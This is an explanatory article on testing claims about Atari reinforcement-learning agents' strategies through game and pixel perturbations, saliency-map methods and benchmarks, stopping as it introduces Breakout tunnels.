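# Perturbation experiments on Atari-playing reinforcement-learning agents: testing what strategy an agent uses

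## Atari agents, claims about their strategies, and how the claims are tested

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and reward. The agent acts in an environment and receives a reward when things go well, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more frequent. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. For more than a decade, researchers have most often trained and compared such agents on a collection of video games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977.

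Agents play many Atari games very well, and people who watch them tend to describe their play in terms of strategies, such as aiming at a gap in the wall, following the ball, or keeping away from enemies. A perturbation experiment tests such a description. A researcher changes the game, or the picture the agent receives, and checks whether the agent then does what the description implies. For example, if an agent plays Pong by following the ball, removing the opponent's paddle from the screen should make little difference to its play.

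Researchers ran most of the foundational experiments between 2017 and 2024 on fairly small networks, each trained from scratch on a single game. Work from 2025 and 2026 has added better tools and a much larger set of altered games.

### What the agent receives and what it returns

The usual software is the Arcade Learning Environment, which Bellemare, Naddaf, Veness and Bowling introduced in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012). Its emulator imitates the console's chips to run the original game code, and it gives learning programs a common interface to hundreds of games. The aim was to measure general competence by testing one learning method on many different games. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues reviewed the platform's use in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) and singled out the Deep Q-Network (DQN) of 2015, the first algorithm to play a large fraction of the games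 at a human level. Another advantage of the games is that commercial developers wrote them for people, so no researcher shaped them to suit an algorithm.

The Atari console has 128 bytes of working memory, which must hold the object positions, the score and the remaining lives. Foley, Tosch and colleagues explain in *TOYBOX* (2018) that the environment can output either the contents of that memory or the screen image, 210 pixels high and 160 wide, at each step. The agents that people credit with strategies nearly always receive the screen image.

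Atari agents receive a reduced version of the game screen. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual steps. Software combines two successive frames by keeping the brighter value of each pixel, because the console sometimes draws only some of the moving objects in a frame. It then turns the result grey, shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels and stacks the latest four pictures, since one still picture cannot show which way a ball is moving. The agent therefore receives 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. It picks an action only on every fourth frame, and the software repeats that action in between. During training, the software also simplifies rewards, giving the agent +1 whenever the score rises and −1 whenever it falls, however large the change.

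In the standard design three convolutional layers, which scan the picture for small local patterns, feed a layer of 512 units, and from there the network produces its output. What the output means depends on the algorithm. A DQN produces one number for each joystick action, the action's Q-value, and the agent takes the action with the highest number. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the quantity that these numbers estimate as

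q_π(s, a) = E_π [ Σ_{k≥1} γ^k R(s_{t+k}) | s_t = s, a_t = a ]

This is the future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy π, the rule that maps states to actions. The factor γ, typically 0.99, makes later rewards count for less. Other algorithms, such as A2C and PPO, output a probability for every action and a single estimate of how good the current state is.

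Such a network has about 1.7 million weights before its output layer, calculated from the layer sizes. None of them is labelled, so a researcher can print every one and still not know whether the agent follows the ball. For a long time the game was no easier to inspect than the agent, because its original code is closed and its memory is a row of unlabelled bytes. Foley and colleagues call this the central challenge for testing.

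In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) argue more generally that an explanation of a deep network can be plausible, confident and wrong with no way to tell, because nobody has independent knowledge of the network's mechanism. With a decision tree, the explanation more or less is the model. They cite a 2017 experiment in which Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor from which the Atari's own chip derives. Engineers understand that processor completely, and the methods produced structure that looked meaningful but did not match how it works.

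### Where claims about strategy come from

Some claims about an agent's strategy come from watching it play, but different strategies can produce the same play. For example, an agent that steers away from enemies and one that repeats a memorised route look alike as long as the enemies follow their usual paths.

Other claims come from saliency maps. A saliency map is a picture that shows how strongly each region of the screen affects the agent's output, by a given measure. The measure varies:

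- Jacobian saliency uses the derivative of the outputs with respect to each pixel.
- Perturbation saliency blurs a small patch and records how far the output moves.
- Object saliency paints over a whole object in the background colour and compares the Q-values.
- Attention saliency needs a network with a built-in component that weights regions of the picture, and displays those weights.

All of these locate pixels that matter but do not show why they matter. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) write in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that these help to find the decisive zones of the input but "do not explain the core reasoning".

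So people have to supply the reasoning themselves, and they do so freely. Yang and colleagues (2018) studied an agent playing Enduro, a racing game in which the driver must overtake a quota of cars each day. With 13 cars left, the salient region moved from the cars to the counter, and they wrote that "the agent celebrates in advance". It is hard to think of an experiment that could disprove this. Zahavy and colleagues (2016) reported that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

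Both examples come from a survey by Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They started from 90 papers that cited one of the four kinds of map and found 11 that used maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. From those 11 they collected 46 claims.

| Kind of saliency map | Jacobian | Perturbation | Object | Attention | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 21 | 11 | 5 | 9 | 46 |
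| Claims that explain the behaviour | 19 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 40 |
| Claims with further experimental evidence | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

All 46 claims identified the salient area as the agent's focus. Forty also explained the agent's behaviour, usually by using the saliency map and the agent's play to infer what it might have learned. Only three were accompanied by any further experiment.

Annasamy and Sycara (2019) suspected that their Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they put one extra pellet next to a path it had followed in training. The agent went past the pellet and continued with its old moves. In Space Invaders, they turned the triangular formation of ships upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left edge and failed to clear the ships. Rupprecht and colleagues (2018) had inferred that a Seaquest agent ignored its oxygen supply. They let it play several more games and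 found that it mostly died of suffocation. The first two tests are effectively perturbation experiments, and each needed only one small change to the screen.

Atrey and colleagues' 2019 survey is small and relies on their own judgment of whether a sentence "offers an explanation", but they print all 46 claims, so readers can check. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes the typical study as a few maps from a single agent, interpreted by eye. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 32 works on saliency maps, 15 of which use attention mechanisms, with most of the experiments on Atari games. It refers readers to Atrey and colleagues for a detailed analysis of how researchers use the maps.

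### From a loose claim to a prediction

Atrey and colleagues propose a fixed form of words for claims that start from a map:

{concept set X} is salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}.

X is something a person can point to on the screen, R is what the network has supposedly learned to detect, and B is a pattern of actions over many frames. Anyone making a claim in this form must name a behaviour that an observer could look for and fail to find, which rules out descriptions such as "celebrating".

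One of the 46 claims comes from Nikulin and colleagues (2019), who wrote that as the oxygen bar in Seaquest runs low, their agent's attention gathers around it and the submarine "reacts by rising". In the fixed form, the claim is that the oxygen bar is salient ⟹ the agent has learned to read how much oxygen is left, resulting in a return to the surface when there is little. To test this, an experimenter can freeze the agent, so that its network no longer learns, and change the stored oxygen level. If the claim is true, the submarine should turn round and go up when the level is set almost to zero just after a dive, and it should stop coming up for air when the level is kept at full. If it surfaces at the old intervals in both conditions, the agent is using some other cue or has a habit of surfacing every so often, and the claim is false of that agent.

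A claim about strategy needs to specify which agent it describes, because "the Seaquest agent" could mean any agent trained on the game. Rupprecht and colleagues' agent suffocated, while Nikulin and colleagues' agent apparently surfaced in time. These results don't contradict each other, because the agents were different networks with different training. Even two agents with the same design and algorithm can differ if their training started from different random seeds.

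Atrey and colleagues' application of their own form has one weakness. Their basic check is whether the saliency pattern on X survives a change to the game that leaves the relevant concept intact. They reason that a frozen network's representation cannot have changed in the meantime. This check provides evidence about the link between X and R, but not about the behavior B. An agent's saliency pattern might shift while it plays exactly as before, or stay the same while its play collapses. Since a claim about strategy is a claim about actions, a full test also needs to record actions, or at least the score.

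### Three places to intervene

It helps to see the agent and the game as a loop:

stored game state → drawing routine → picture → network → action → (through the game's rules) next stored game state

A researcher can break into this loop at three points.

A **pixel perturbation** changes the picture the network receives without changing the game. If you paint the ball out of the picture, it is still in the game's memory and still bounces. Saliency methods that blur or mask parts of the picture are pixel perturbations. In causal modelling terms, they give the picture a second cause besides the game state. The altered picture may be one the game's drawing routine could never produce, and Atrey and colleagues warn that the network's response to such a picture may not be well defined. An odd response to a blurred patch could be caused by the blur itself rather than by the loss of what the patch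 showed.

A **game-state perturbation** changes the game's stored variables and lets the game draw the result as usual. Every image the agent then receives is a valid game image, and the change also affects how the game plays. For example, a brick that the researcher removes from memory no longer deflects the ball.

A **rule change** alters how one state leads to the next, for instance how enemies move or how fast cars drive. Witty and colleagues prefer not to count this as a test of generalization, because they see an agent under new rules as facing a new task, which makes the problem transfer learning. That seems too strict for testing claims about strategy, since some of those claims are about how an agent responds to movement. Their concern is still fair, since a score may drop after a rule change because the new game requires different play.

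Atrey and colleagues sort changes in another way, by what else changes along with the pixels.

| Class | Picture | Game state | Concept in the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | changes | same | same | faint noise that people cannot see |
| Semantics-preserving | changes | changes | same | mirroring the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | changes | changes | changes | teleporting the player to a new position |

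The term "fat-hand" comes from the causal inference literature and describes an experimenter who reaches in to move one thing and knocks over several others. For example, teleporting the player in a maze game also changes its distance to every enemy, its distance to the unvisited corridors and its escape route. If the agent then behaves differently, nobody can tell which change caused it.

The class depends on the claim as much as on the edit. The same teleport doesn't change the displayed score, so it preserves the relevant concept for a claim about the score. The table also conflicts with the definition that Atrey and colleagues give alongside it when a researcher changes the concept in a claim on purpose, such as by moving an enemy closer to test a claim about close enemies. This edit is a fat-hand change according to the table's columns, but not according to the definition, which refers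 to unintended side effects. The definition is more useful.

### States the agent could and could not have met

A claim about an agent's strategy also covers games that no one has watched it play, so it matters whether the test situation is new to the agent. Witty and colleagues divide all possible states of a game into three sets.

A trained agent's *on-policy* states are those it reaches with probability greater than some tiny α when it starts from one of its usual starting positions and follows its policy π. A state is *off-policy* for this agent if some other policy reaches it with probability greater than α but π does not. An *unreachable* state is a valid state that no policy reaches from the permitted starting positions. In symbols, S_off = S_reachable \ S_on, and S_unreachable = S \ S_reachable.

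Here S contains only states for which the game's rules define what happens next. A screen of random pixels is therefore not a state of Pong, not even an unreachable one, and playing badly on it should not count against an agent.

The toy example is a grid on which the agent can move right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. Every move takes it one column to the right, so it can never reach the upper left corner from its fixed start. If someone placed it there, it could still reach the goal.

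Witty and colleagues say an agent does well in a set of states if its estimated return is close to the return it actually gets, |q̂(s, a) − q_π(s, a)| < δ, and that return is close to the best possible one, q*(s, a) − q_π(s, a) < β. They call doing well in on-policy states repetition, in off-policy states interpolation, and in unreachable states extrapolation. Researchers measure repetition when they run an agent in its training game. Because nobody knows q* for a real Atari game, Witty and colleagues also train benchmark agents on each altered condition to see what score a network can reach there.

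Off-policy states are easy to produce. A researcher can force a few random actions in the middle of a game, or start the agent from a position in a human's or another agent's game. But the agent may have visited those states while exploring in training, and an outsider usually has no record of whether it did. The agent cannot have visited unreachable states in training, although producing them requires an editable version of the game, in which researchers can add or remove an object or change one of its properties.

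In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the player earns points by walking along line segments for the first time, which fills them in. Witty and colleagues filled in one segment before the start. No sequence of moves can produce that position, but a person would hardly notice the difference, and if anything it helps the player because the level is closer to completion. With this change, the trained DQN collected about a tenth of its usual reward. The result comes from one network and one hand-picked segment.

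### Tools for altering a game

The Arcade Learning Environment can start and run a game, but it has no built-in way to move an object in the game, such as a brick. Researchers have worked around this by rewriting the games and by altering the console's memory.

Witty and colleagues rewrote Amidar for their study, and the group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst extended the idea in Toybox, which reimplements Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders. A second paper entitled *TOYBOX* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) describes the design. Each game keeps one record, Config, of what is set at the start of an episode, such as the board layout, and another, State, of what can change from frame to frame. A user can pause a game at any moment, export a record as text, edit it and resume play. In Amidar, a dozen lines of code replace the five enemies with five new ones that chase the player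 on sight. Toybox therefore covers game-state perturbations and a good range of rule changes for these games.

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) keeps the original games and overwrites the console's memory while they run. It builds on earlier work that identified which byte stores what. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, bytes 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and writing zero into all of them turns every car black. Bytes 33 to 43 control how the cars move, and setting them to equal values makes the cars drive in line. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in both byte 21 and byte 50, but only overwriting byte 21 moves the paddle. The game does not use a new value written to byte 50 and replaces it at the next step.

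HackAtari can apply an edit once, when a game starts, or at every step, and it can also replace the reward. The timing of an edit affects how to interpret the result. Setting the oxygen in Seaquest to full once is a game-state perturbation. Setting it to full at every step, as HackAtari's Infinite Oxygen option does, amounts to a rule change because air no longer runs out. The memory edit that stops the Pong opponent from following the ball is also a rule change. The collection began in June 2024 with 50 variations on 16 games, and a year later Blüml and colleagues counted more than 224 on more than 33 games.

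HackAtari can change only what is stored in the 128 bytes of memory. The ladders in Kangaroo, for instance, are part of the fixed game program, so no memory edit can move them. This is one reason much the same group has now returned to rewriting games. JAXtari, from 2026, reimplements 45 games in JAX, a programming library for graphics processors and similar accelerator chips. Delfosse and colleagues provide two ways to alter a JAXtari game. An internal modification replaces a piece of the game, such as an enemy's behaviour, the strength of gravity or the shape of an object, before the program compiles. A post-step modification adjusts the state after each step. Either method can change things that HackAtari cannot, including the ladders.

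JAXtari's speed may matter as much as its flexibility. A PPO agent that learns from screen images completes 100 million training steps in under an hour on one graphics processor. At that speed, a researcher can train twenty agents from different seeds in about a day to find out whether they share a strategy.

JAXtari, however, has no ready-made modifications for Amidar yet. Its eight for Breakout change colours, paddle size, ball speed and the ball's path, but none rearranges the bricks. Anyone who wants to repeat the older experiments on these two games will have to write the modifications first.

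### Whether a rewritten game can stand in for the original

Tosch and colleagues give three reasons why they could not copy a game exactly when they rewrote it: the source code is not available, no formal specification exists, and working out an arbitrary program from its behaviour is extremely hard. Informal documents can also be wrong, as in Atari's own manual for Breakout, which refers to a row of bricks that the game does not have.

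They also used agents rather than human judges to compare the Toybox and Arcade Learning Environment versions of each game, because a network can respond to differences that no person would notice. They trained ten agents per game with each of three algorithms (A2C, ACKTR and PPO2), for 50 million steps per agent. The ten agents differed only in their training seed. Every agent then played thirty games. Scores were similar in the two environments, and the agents ranked in roughly the same order in both.

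One exception was Breakout, where one of the ten ACKTR seeds produced an agent that almost never scored, with averages below 2. Another was Space Invaders, where the scores are not comparable because Toybox has only the first level and the original continues to others.

The JAXtari developers ran a more elaborate check. One language model compiled a specification of each game from manuals and official documentation, and a second compared the new code with that specification, looking for missing rules and undocumented ones. Human experts then reviewed the findings and played the original and new versions side by side. In Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping on ice floes and loses a block each time they reverse a floe's direction. The audit found code that let the player reverse floes without losing a block once the igloo was complete, which matched the original game even though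 it looked like a mistake.

Finally, Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on 15 games in both versions, with three seeds each. The learning curves were similar, and the final scores were of the same order of magnitude, which is a fairly loose standard. They acknowledge that small differences in timing, collisions and random numbers may remain.

These checks establish that the copy is about as hard to learn as the original. A strategy test also requires agents to rely on the same cues in both, which similar scores cannot guarantee. The closest thing to direct evidence is a remark in the JAXtari paper that agents find identical shortcuts in the two versions, for example in Kangaroo and Bank Heist. The same paper concedes that an agent trained in one simulator cannot simply continue playing in another, because its policy is too sensitive to minor details. In practice, then, an experiment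 in Toybox or JAXtari tests an agent trained in that simulator. If the original claim was about an agent trained in the Arcade Learning Environment, the experiment tests a similar agent rather than the original, which HackAtari can test directly.

Maier and colleagues copied the Atari console rather than the games. Their two versions run the original game programs, and on all 64 games they tried, the memory matched the reference emulator byte for byte and the screen matched pixel for pixel. (One version is called JAXTARI and is unrelated to JAXtari.) Both versions also let a user calculate which bytes of memory or program a given pixel depends on, which might spare researchers the kind of search that Pong's duplicate byte required. So far they have demonstrated this calculation on the path from the joystick to the screen, without a trained agent playing.

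## Blurred pixels and a planted cue

Editing a game takes special software, but anyone who can run a trained network can alter its input image. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) presents a popular kind of saliency map built from such alterations. The researchers blur a small region of the current frame, run the network again and measure how much its output changes, then repeat this across the whole frame. They also trained some agents whose main cue they knew in advance, so that they could check the map against a known answer.

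### How the blur method works

The agents in the study learned with A3C. As with A2C and PPO, their network outputs action probabilities and an estimate of the state's value. It receives one grey frame of 80 by 80 pixels at a time, rather than a stack of four, and uses a memory layer of 256 units (an LSTM) to carry over information from earlier frames.

The blurred frame is

Φ(I_t, i, j) = I_t ⊙ (1 − M(i, j)) + A(I_t, σ_A) ⊙ M(i, j)

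- I_t is the frame at time t, a grid of pixel brightnesses.
- (i, j) is the pixel at the centre of the blur.
- A(I_t, σ_A) is the same frame after a Gaussian blur with a width of σ_A = 3 pixels.
- M(i, j) is a mask the size of the frame. Its values lie between 0 and 1 and follow a bell curve around (i, j) with a variance of 25, which is a standard deviation of 5 pixels.
- ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel.

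The result is mostly the blurred frame near (i, j) and the original frame far from it. If the mask peaks at 1, its weight is 0.61 five pixels from (i, j) and 0.14 ten pixels away. The blurred spot is therefore fairly large for an 80-pixel screen, and one blur covers both the ball and the paddle when they are about to meet.

The saliency of that spot for the choice of action is

S_π(t, i, j) = ½ ‖π_u(I_{1:t}) − π_u(I′_{1:t})‖²

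Here I_{1:t} is the sequence of frames up to time t, and I′_{1:t} is the same sequence with the last frame replaced by Φ. The network's logits, π_u, are the raw outputs, one per action, that a softmax function turns into probabilities. The squared double bars denote the sum of the squared differences across actions. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they gave sharper maps than probabilities did. A separate map for the state estimate V uses S_V = ½ ‖V(I_{1:t}) − V(I′_{1:t})‖².

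They calculate these scores at every fifth pixel in each direction, so one map takes 16 × 16 = 256 blurred frames. They then stretch the map to cover the game screen.

### A small example

Take a game like Pong with three actions. All the probabilities below are invented.

| Picture | Up | Stay | Down | Saliency from logits | Same formula with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | | |
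| Ball blurred | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.068 |
| Score display blurred | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.004 |

The probabilities determine the logits only up to a shared constant, so we can take each logit to be the natural logarithm of its probability. For the ball, the differences are ln(0.70/0.40) = 0.56, ln(0.20/0.35) = −0.56 and ln(0.10/0.25) = −0.92, so S = ½ (0.31 + 0.31 + 0.84) = 0.73. For the score display, the differences are −0.03, −0.22 and 1.20, which gives S = 0.75.

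Blurring the ball cut the probability of moving up from 0.70 to 0.40, while blurring the score display hardly changed it. The map would still show the score display as slightly more important than the ball, but only because blurring the display made an unlikely action even less likely, which counts as a big change on a logarithmic scale.

The formula also responds to changes that don't affect the agent's choice. If a blur raised all three logits by 1, every probability would stay the same, but S would be ½ × 3 = 1.5. Because the formula squares the differences, the map cannot show whether a blur made the chosen action more or less likely.

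### Agents with hint pixels

To test the method, Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" at the top of every frame. In each frame, they lit the pixel that stood for an expert agent's most probable action. They then used supervised learning to train new agents to predict that action from the frames, so the new agents learned from the expert's actions rather than from rewards.

The "control" agents had the same training, except that their hint pixels took random values. They could predict the expert's actions only by using the game itself, whereas the "overfit" agents could read those actions from the hint pixels at the top of the screen.

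When training stopped after three million frames, all of these agents had average scores at or above human baselines, though the paper gives no exact figures. Greydanus and colleagues could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play. But the saliency maps differed clearly in all three games (Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders), and the hint pixels stood out in the overfit agents' maps.

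They also showed videos of one overfit and one control agent playing Breakout to 31 students, first without saliency maps and then with them. Without the maps, 15 students thought the overfit agent had the more robust strategy, 11 chose the control agent and 5 could not tell. With the maps, 8 chose the overfit agent, 18 chose the control agent and 5 still could not tell. When the survey asked what the overfit agent mainly used, 21 students answered correctly once they had seen the maps. (The counts come from the percentages in the paper.)

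### Why a known cue matters

When a saliency map of an ordinary agent looks strange, nobody can tell whether the agent or the map is at fault. Maier and colleagues point out that Greydanus and colleagues verify their maps only in the hint-pixel experiment, where they could do so because they had inserted the cue themselves.

The control agents are just as important to the design because their hint pixels are in the same place and equally conspicuous. If the maps had highlighted those pixels too, the method would only have been detecting bright dots.

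The experiment leaves some doubt about how much the overfit agents relied on the hints. Greydanus and colleagues infer that reliance from the training and report no games with false hints. If the hints had pointed left for a whole game of Breakout and the paddle had gone left, that would have settled the question. In some frames the maps highlighted both the hint pixels and the ball, so the overfit agents may have used both.

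The cue was also very easy to find. It sat apart from everything else, never moved, and gave the complete answer in a single frame. A Gaussian blur of width 3 leaves a single lit pixel with less than 2% of its brightness, which practically deletes it. Success with hint pixels is therefore weak evidence that the maps can reveal a strategy such as aiming for a gap in a wall, which depends on many bricks and on how the ball moves over time.

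Finally, these networks had learned by imitation. *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022) explains that it is much harder to plant a cue for an agent that learns from rewards. Such an agent has no fixed set of labelled pictures to manipulate, and it is unclear how its long-term decisions should respond to an artificial feature. Greydanus and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every frame a correct answer, but the agents whose strategies people want to explain usually did not learn that way.

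### Five methods on four agents

Huber and colleagues tested saliency maps on agents that had learned from rewards. They trained one DQN each for Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout and took 1,000 states from each game. They compared five methods, all of which alter the picture and run the network again:

- **Occlusion Sensitivity** covers a small square with a fixed colour and records how far the Q-value of the chosen action drops.
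- **Noise Sensitivity** is their name for the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues. With a DQN, the Q-values of all the actions take the place of the logits.
- **RISE** dims the picture with hundreds or thousands of random masks. A pixel scores highly if the Q-value tends to be high when that pixel stays visible.
- **LIME** divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, deletes random combinations of patches, and fits a simple model that predicts the output from the patches that remain.
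- **SARFA**, which Puri and colleagues proposed in 2020, looks for regions that affect the chosen action specifically.

SARFA's score is S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp), where Δp is the drop in the probability of the chosen action when the region changes. K is close to 1 if the probabilities of the other actions stay in the same proportions, and it falls towards 0 as those proportions shift. In the invented example above, SARFA gives 0.46 for the ball and −0.04 for the score display, so it avoids the logit formula's mistake.

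Each method has settings, such as the size of the square or circle. Researchers often adjust these until the maps look convincing. Huber and colleagues instead tried 4,918 combinations. For each method, they kept the combination that scored best on their own test among those that took no more than three seconds to compute a map.

### Randomising the network's weights

A map that explains what a network has learned should change when the network's learned weights are replaced with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues used this as a check for image classifiers in 2018, and Huber and colleagues applied it to Atari agents. Huber's group randomized the weights one layer at a time, starting with the output layer and working down through the network. After each step they redrew the map and compared it with the original, using three measures of similarity.

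Most of the methods passed. LIME did poorly on one measure, probably because that measure picks up the edges between patches, which stay in place whatever the network's weights are. Noise Sensitivity had a more serious problem, because randomizing the output layer changed its maps only a little. That layer turns what the network has detected into a preference for one action over another, so a map that hardly depends on it can't explain much about why the agent chose an action.

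To find the cause, Huber and colleagues tried two modifications. Painting the circles black instead of blurring them made little difference. Measuring the change for only the chosen action, instead of adding up the changes for all actions, made the maps depend far more on the output layer. The fault therefore lies mainly in the formula, not the blur. The same fault put the score display ahead of the ball in the example.

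This result is compatible with the success of the hint-pixel test. The earlier layers of a network can learn to respond strongly to a hint, and a blur that disrupts their response will change the outputs under almost any output weights. A map made by blurring can therefore show correctly that the network detects something at the top of the screen without reliably showing how that affects the action.

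### Restoring pixels in order of importance

The other test in the benchmark by Huber and colleagues starts with a fully covered picture and uncovers it 84 pixels at a time, beginning with the pixels that the map ranks highest. After each step, the researchers run the network and record its output for the action it originally chose. If the map ranks the pixels that matter highest, the output rises early and the area under the curve of recorded outputs is large. Uncovering pixels in random order gives a baseline.

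They measured two outputs because a Q-value combines two things, namely how good the situation is and how good the action is. One was the Q-value itself, divided by its value for the original picture. The other was the advantage, which is the action's Q-value minus the average over all actions:

A(I, a) = q(I, a) − (1/|A|) Σ_{a′} q(I, a′)

where |A| is the number of actions. The advantage is the more relevant measure for claims about strategy, because it drops whatever all the actions have in common. The table gives the average area under the curve for the advantage when the cover is black. The LIME column shows the best of three versions.

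| Game | Occlusion | Noise (blur) | SARFA | RISE | LIME | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Breakout | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Frostbite | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

SARFA did best in three games and LIME did best in Breakout. The blur method beat random order in all four games, but only narrowly in Frostbite. When random noise covered the picture instead of black, the blur method beat random order in only three of eight comparisons (four games, two outputs each). Random order beat all five methods from the main comparison in Frostbite and Space Invaders when noise was used and the output was the advantage.

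The values behind these averages vary widely between states. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, the blur method's average of 0.15 has a standard deviation of 0.3. The benchmark also used one agent per game, so the ranking might differ with another training seed.

The difference between the two outputs is visible in the maps. In Ms. Pac-Man, the other methods often highlighted the displayed score, but none of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues examined did. The score is a good indicator of how well the game is going, but a player does not need it to choose a move. A highlighted score may therefore mean only that the display affects the network's estimate of the situation.

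### What to put in place of removed pixels

Any method that removes part of a picture has to replace it with something. Greydanus and colleagues chose a blur because a grey square adds its own colours and edges. In their example, adding a grey square makes a classifier more confident that the picture shows an elephant. They argued that a blur only makes the network less certain where things are.

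Huber and colleagues' results show how much the choice matters. They drew Occlusion Sensitivity maps once with black squares and once with grey squares, then ran the restoration test on both. These are the areas under the curve for the Q-value:

| Map | Ms. Pac-Man, black cover | Ms. Pac-Man, noise cover | Frostbite, black cover | Frostbite, noise cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black squares | 3.08 | 0.54 | 5.65 | 0.56 |
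| Grey squares | 0.32 | 2.98 | 0.50 | 3.54 |
| Random order | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.88 |

Each map does very well with squares of one colour and worse than random order with squares of the other. The agents and states are the same, and only the colour differs.

Blurring had the same weakness it was meant to fix, since SARFA's score still depended on the type of cover. For the advantage in Ms. Pac-Man, SARFA with black circles scored 1.70 under a black cover and −0.74 under noise. With blurred circles, it scored 0.23 under a black cover and 1.12 under noise.

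An area of uniform brightness also looks the same after blurring, so its saliency is zero even if the network relies on it. The method is therefore good at finding small, sharp-edged objects such as balls and bullets, but it can miss the importance of a large empty space.

Huber and colleagues conclude that none of the methods can identify the most relevant region in general, and that researchers should choose a narrower question and replacement pixels that suit it. Most Atari backgrounds are black, so a black patch more or less deletes an object, and SARFA with black patches can show which objects' presence affected the choice of action. A blur suits questions about how precisely the agent needs to locate something. Object saliency removes whole objects, so it at least avoids leaving part of one on the screen.

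If the game is editable, a researcher could improve on this further by having the game draw the frame without the object and passing that frame to the network while the real game continues. Even this would not be perfectly neutral. In normal play, the ball is missing from a Pong screen only between points, so the agent may respond as it does then.

### From one frame to a whole game

The game could not have produced any of the blurred frames, and the network was not trained on such images. Some of Huber and colleagues' agents gave a completely covered screen a higher value than the real screen, and others gave it a strongly negative value. Neither value is meaningful, because a covered screen shows nothing of the game. A small blur changes the image much less, but nobody knows how far an image can depart from real frames before the network's output stops being informative.

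Blurring the ball can also change the agent's output without changing how it plays. In the invented example, "up" remains the most probable action after the blur, so an agent that always takes the most probable action would still choose it. Even if the action did change, the next frame would be unblurred and the agent could correct itself. But if every frame were blurred, small effects might add up to a lost game. Testing this would require blurring the ball for entire games and comparing the scores.

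The formula blurs only the latest frame, so the memory layer still carries information about where the ball was before. Low saliency on the ball could mean that the agent ignores it, or that memory makes up for the blurred frame. This ambiguity affects Greydanus and colleagues' claim that their Pong agent gives little attention to the ball while it positions its paddle. They also tried shrinking the memory layer's contents by 1%, and in Pong and Breakout this had the greatest effect just before the ball reached the paddle. They call the result preliminary because the agent might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

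Blurring can also understate the importance of cues that carry the same information. If an agent can work out the right action from either the hint pixels or the ball, blurring only one may change very little, so both can look unimportant. RISE and LIME are less prone to this problem because they cover many regions at once.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* mainly uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an output back through the network layer by layer. This method gives sharper maps than blurring and needs fewer runs of the network. The study adds up the saliency on each object over a fixed set of 50 frames and follows the totals through training. Because the frames stay the same, any change in the totals must come from the network's weights. As a cross-check, the study repeats its key results with gradient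 maps and with blurring.

The study also compares agents trained with four algorithms (A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN) on the same frames. This serves a similar purpose to the control agents in the hint-pixel experiment, because an object's brightness and size are the same for every agent. The authors accept that these totals cannot show whether an agent uses what the map highlights, so they also recolour the bricks and the area around the score in Breakout and measure how the agents then play.

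Researchers continue to build on the older maps. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes one explanation system that includes maps based on the blur method, so any errors in the maps would carry over into the system's explanations.

The differentiable console built by Maier and colleagues offers another way to test a method against a known answer. In Space Invaders, the joystick moves the cannon, and the console's program shows exactly how. The ordinary gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick was zero everywhere, because the cannon's position is a whole number and gradients cannot pass through it. A saliency map based on that gradient would have wrongly shown that the joystick has no effect on the screen. A smoothed version of the calculation put all the saliency on the cannon. Maier and colleagues have not yet used the console to rank saliency methods.

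## Breakout: does the agent aim at tunnels?

The best-known claim about an Atari agent's strategy comes from Breakout. The player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball up at a wall of bricks. When the ball hits a brick, the brick disappears, the score goes up and the ball bounces back. If the ball gets past the paddle, the player loses a life. The angle of the rebound depends on which part of the paddle the ball hits, so the player can steer the ball by positioning the paddle.

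A tunnel is a column with no bricks left in it. A ball that goes up through a tunnel bounces between the ceiling and the top of the brick wall, quickly destroying many bricks, and the player can't lose the ball while it stays there.

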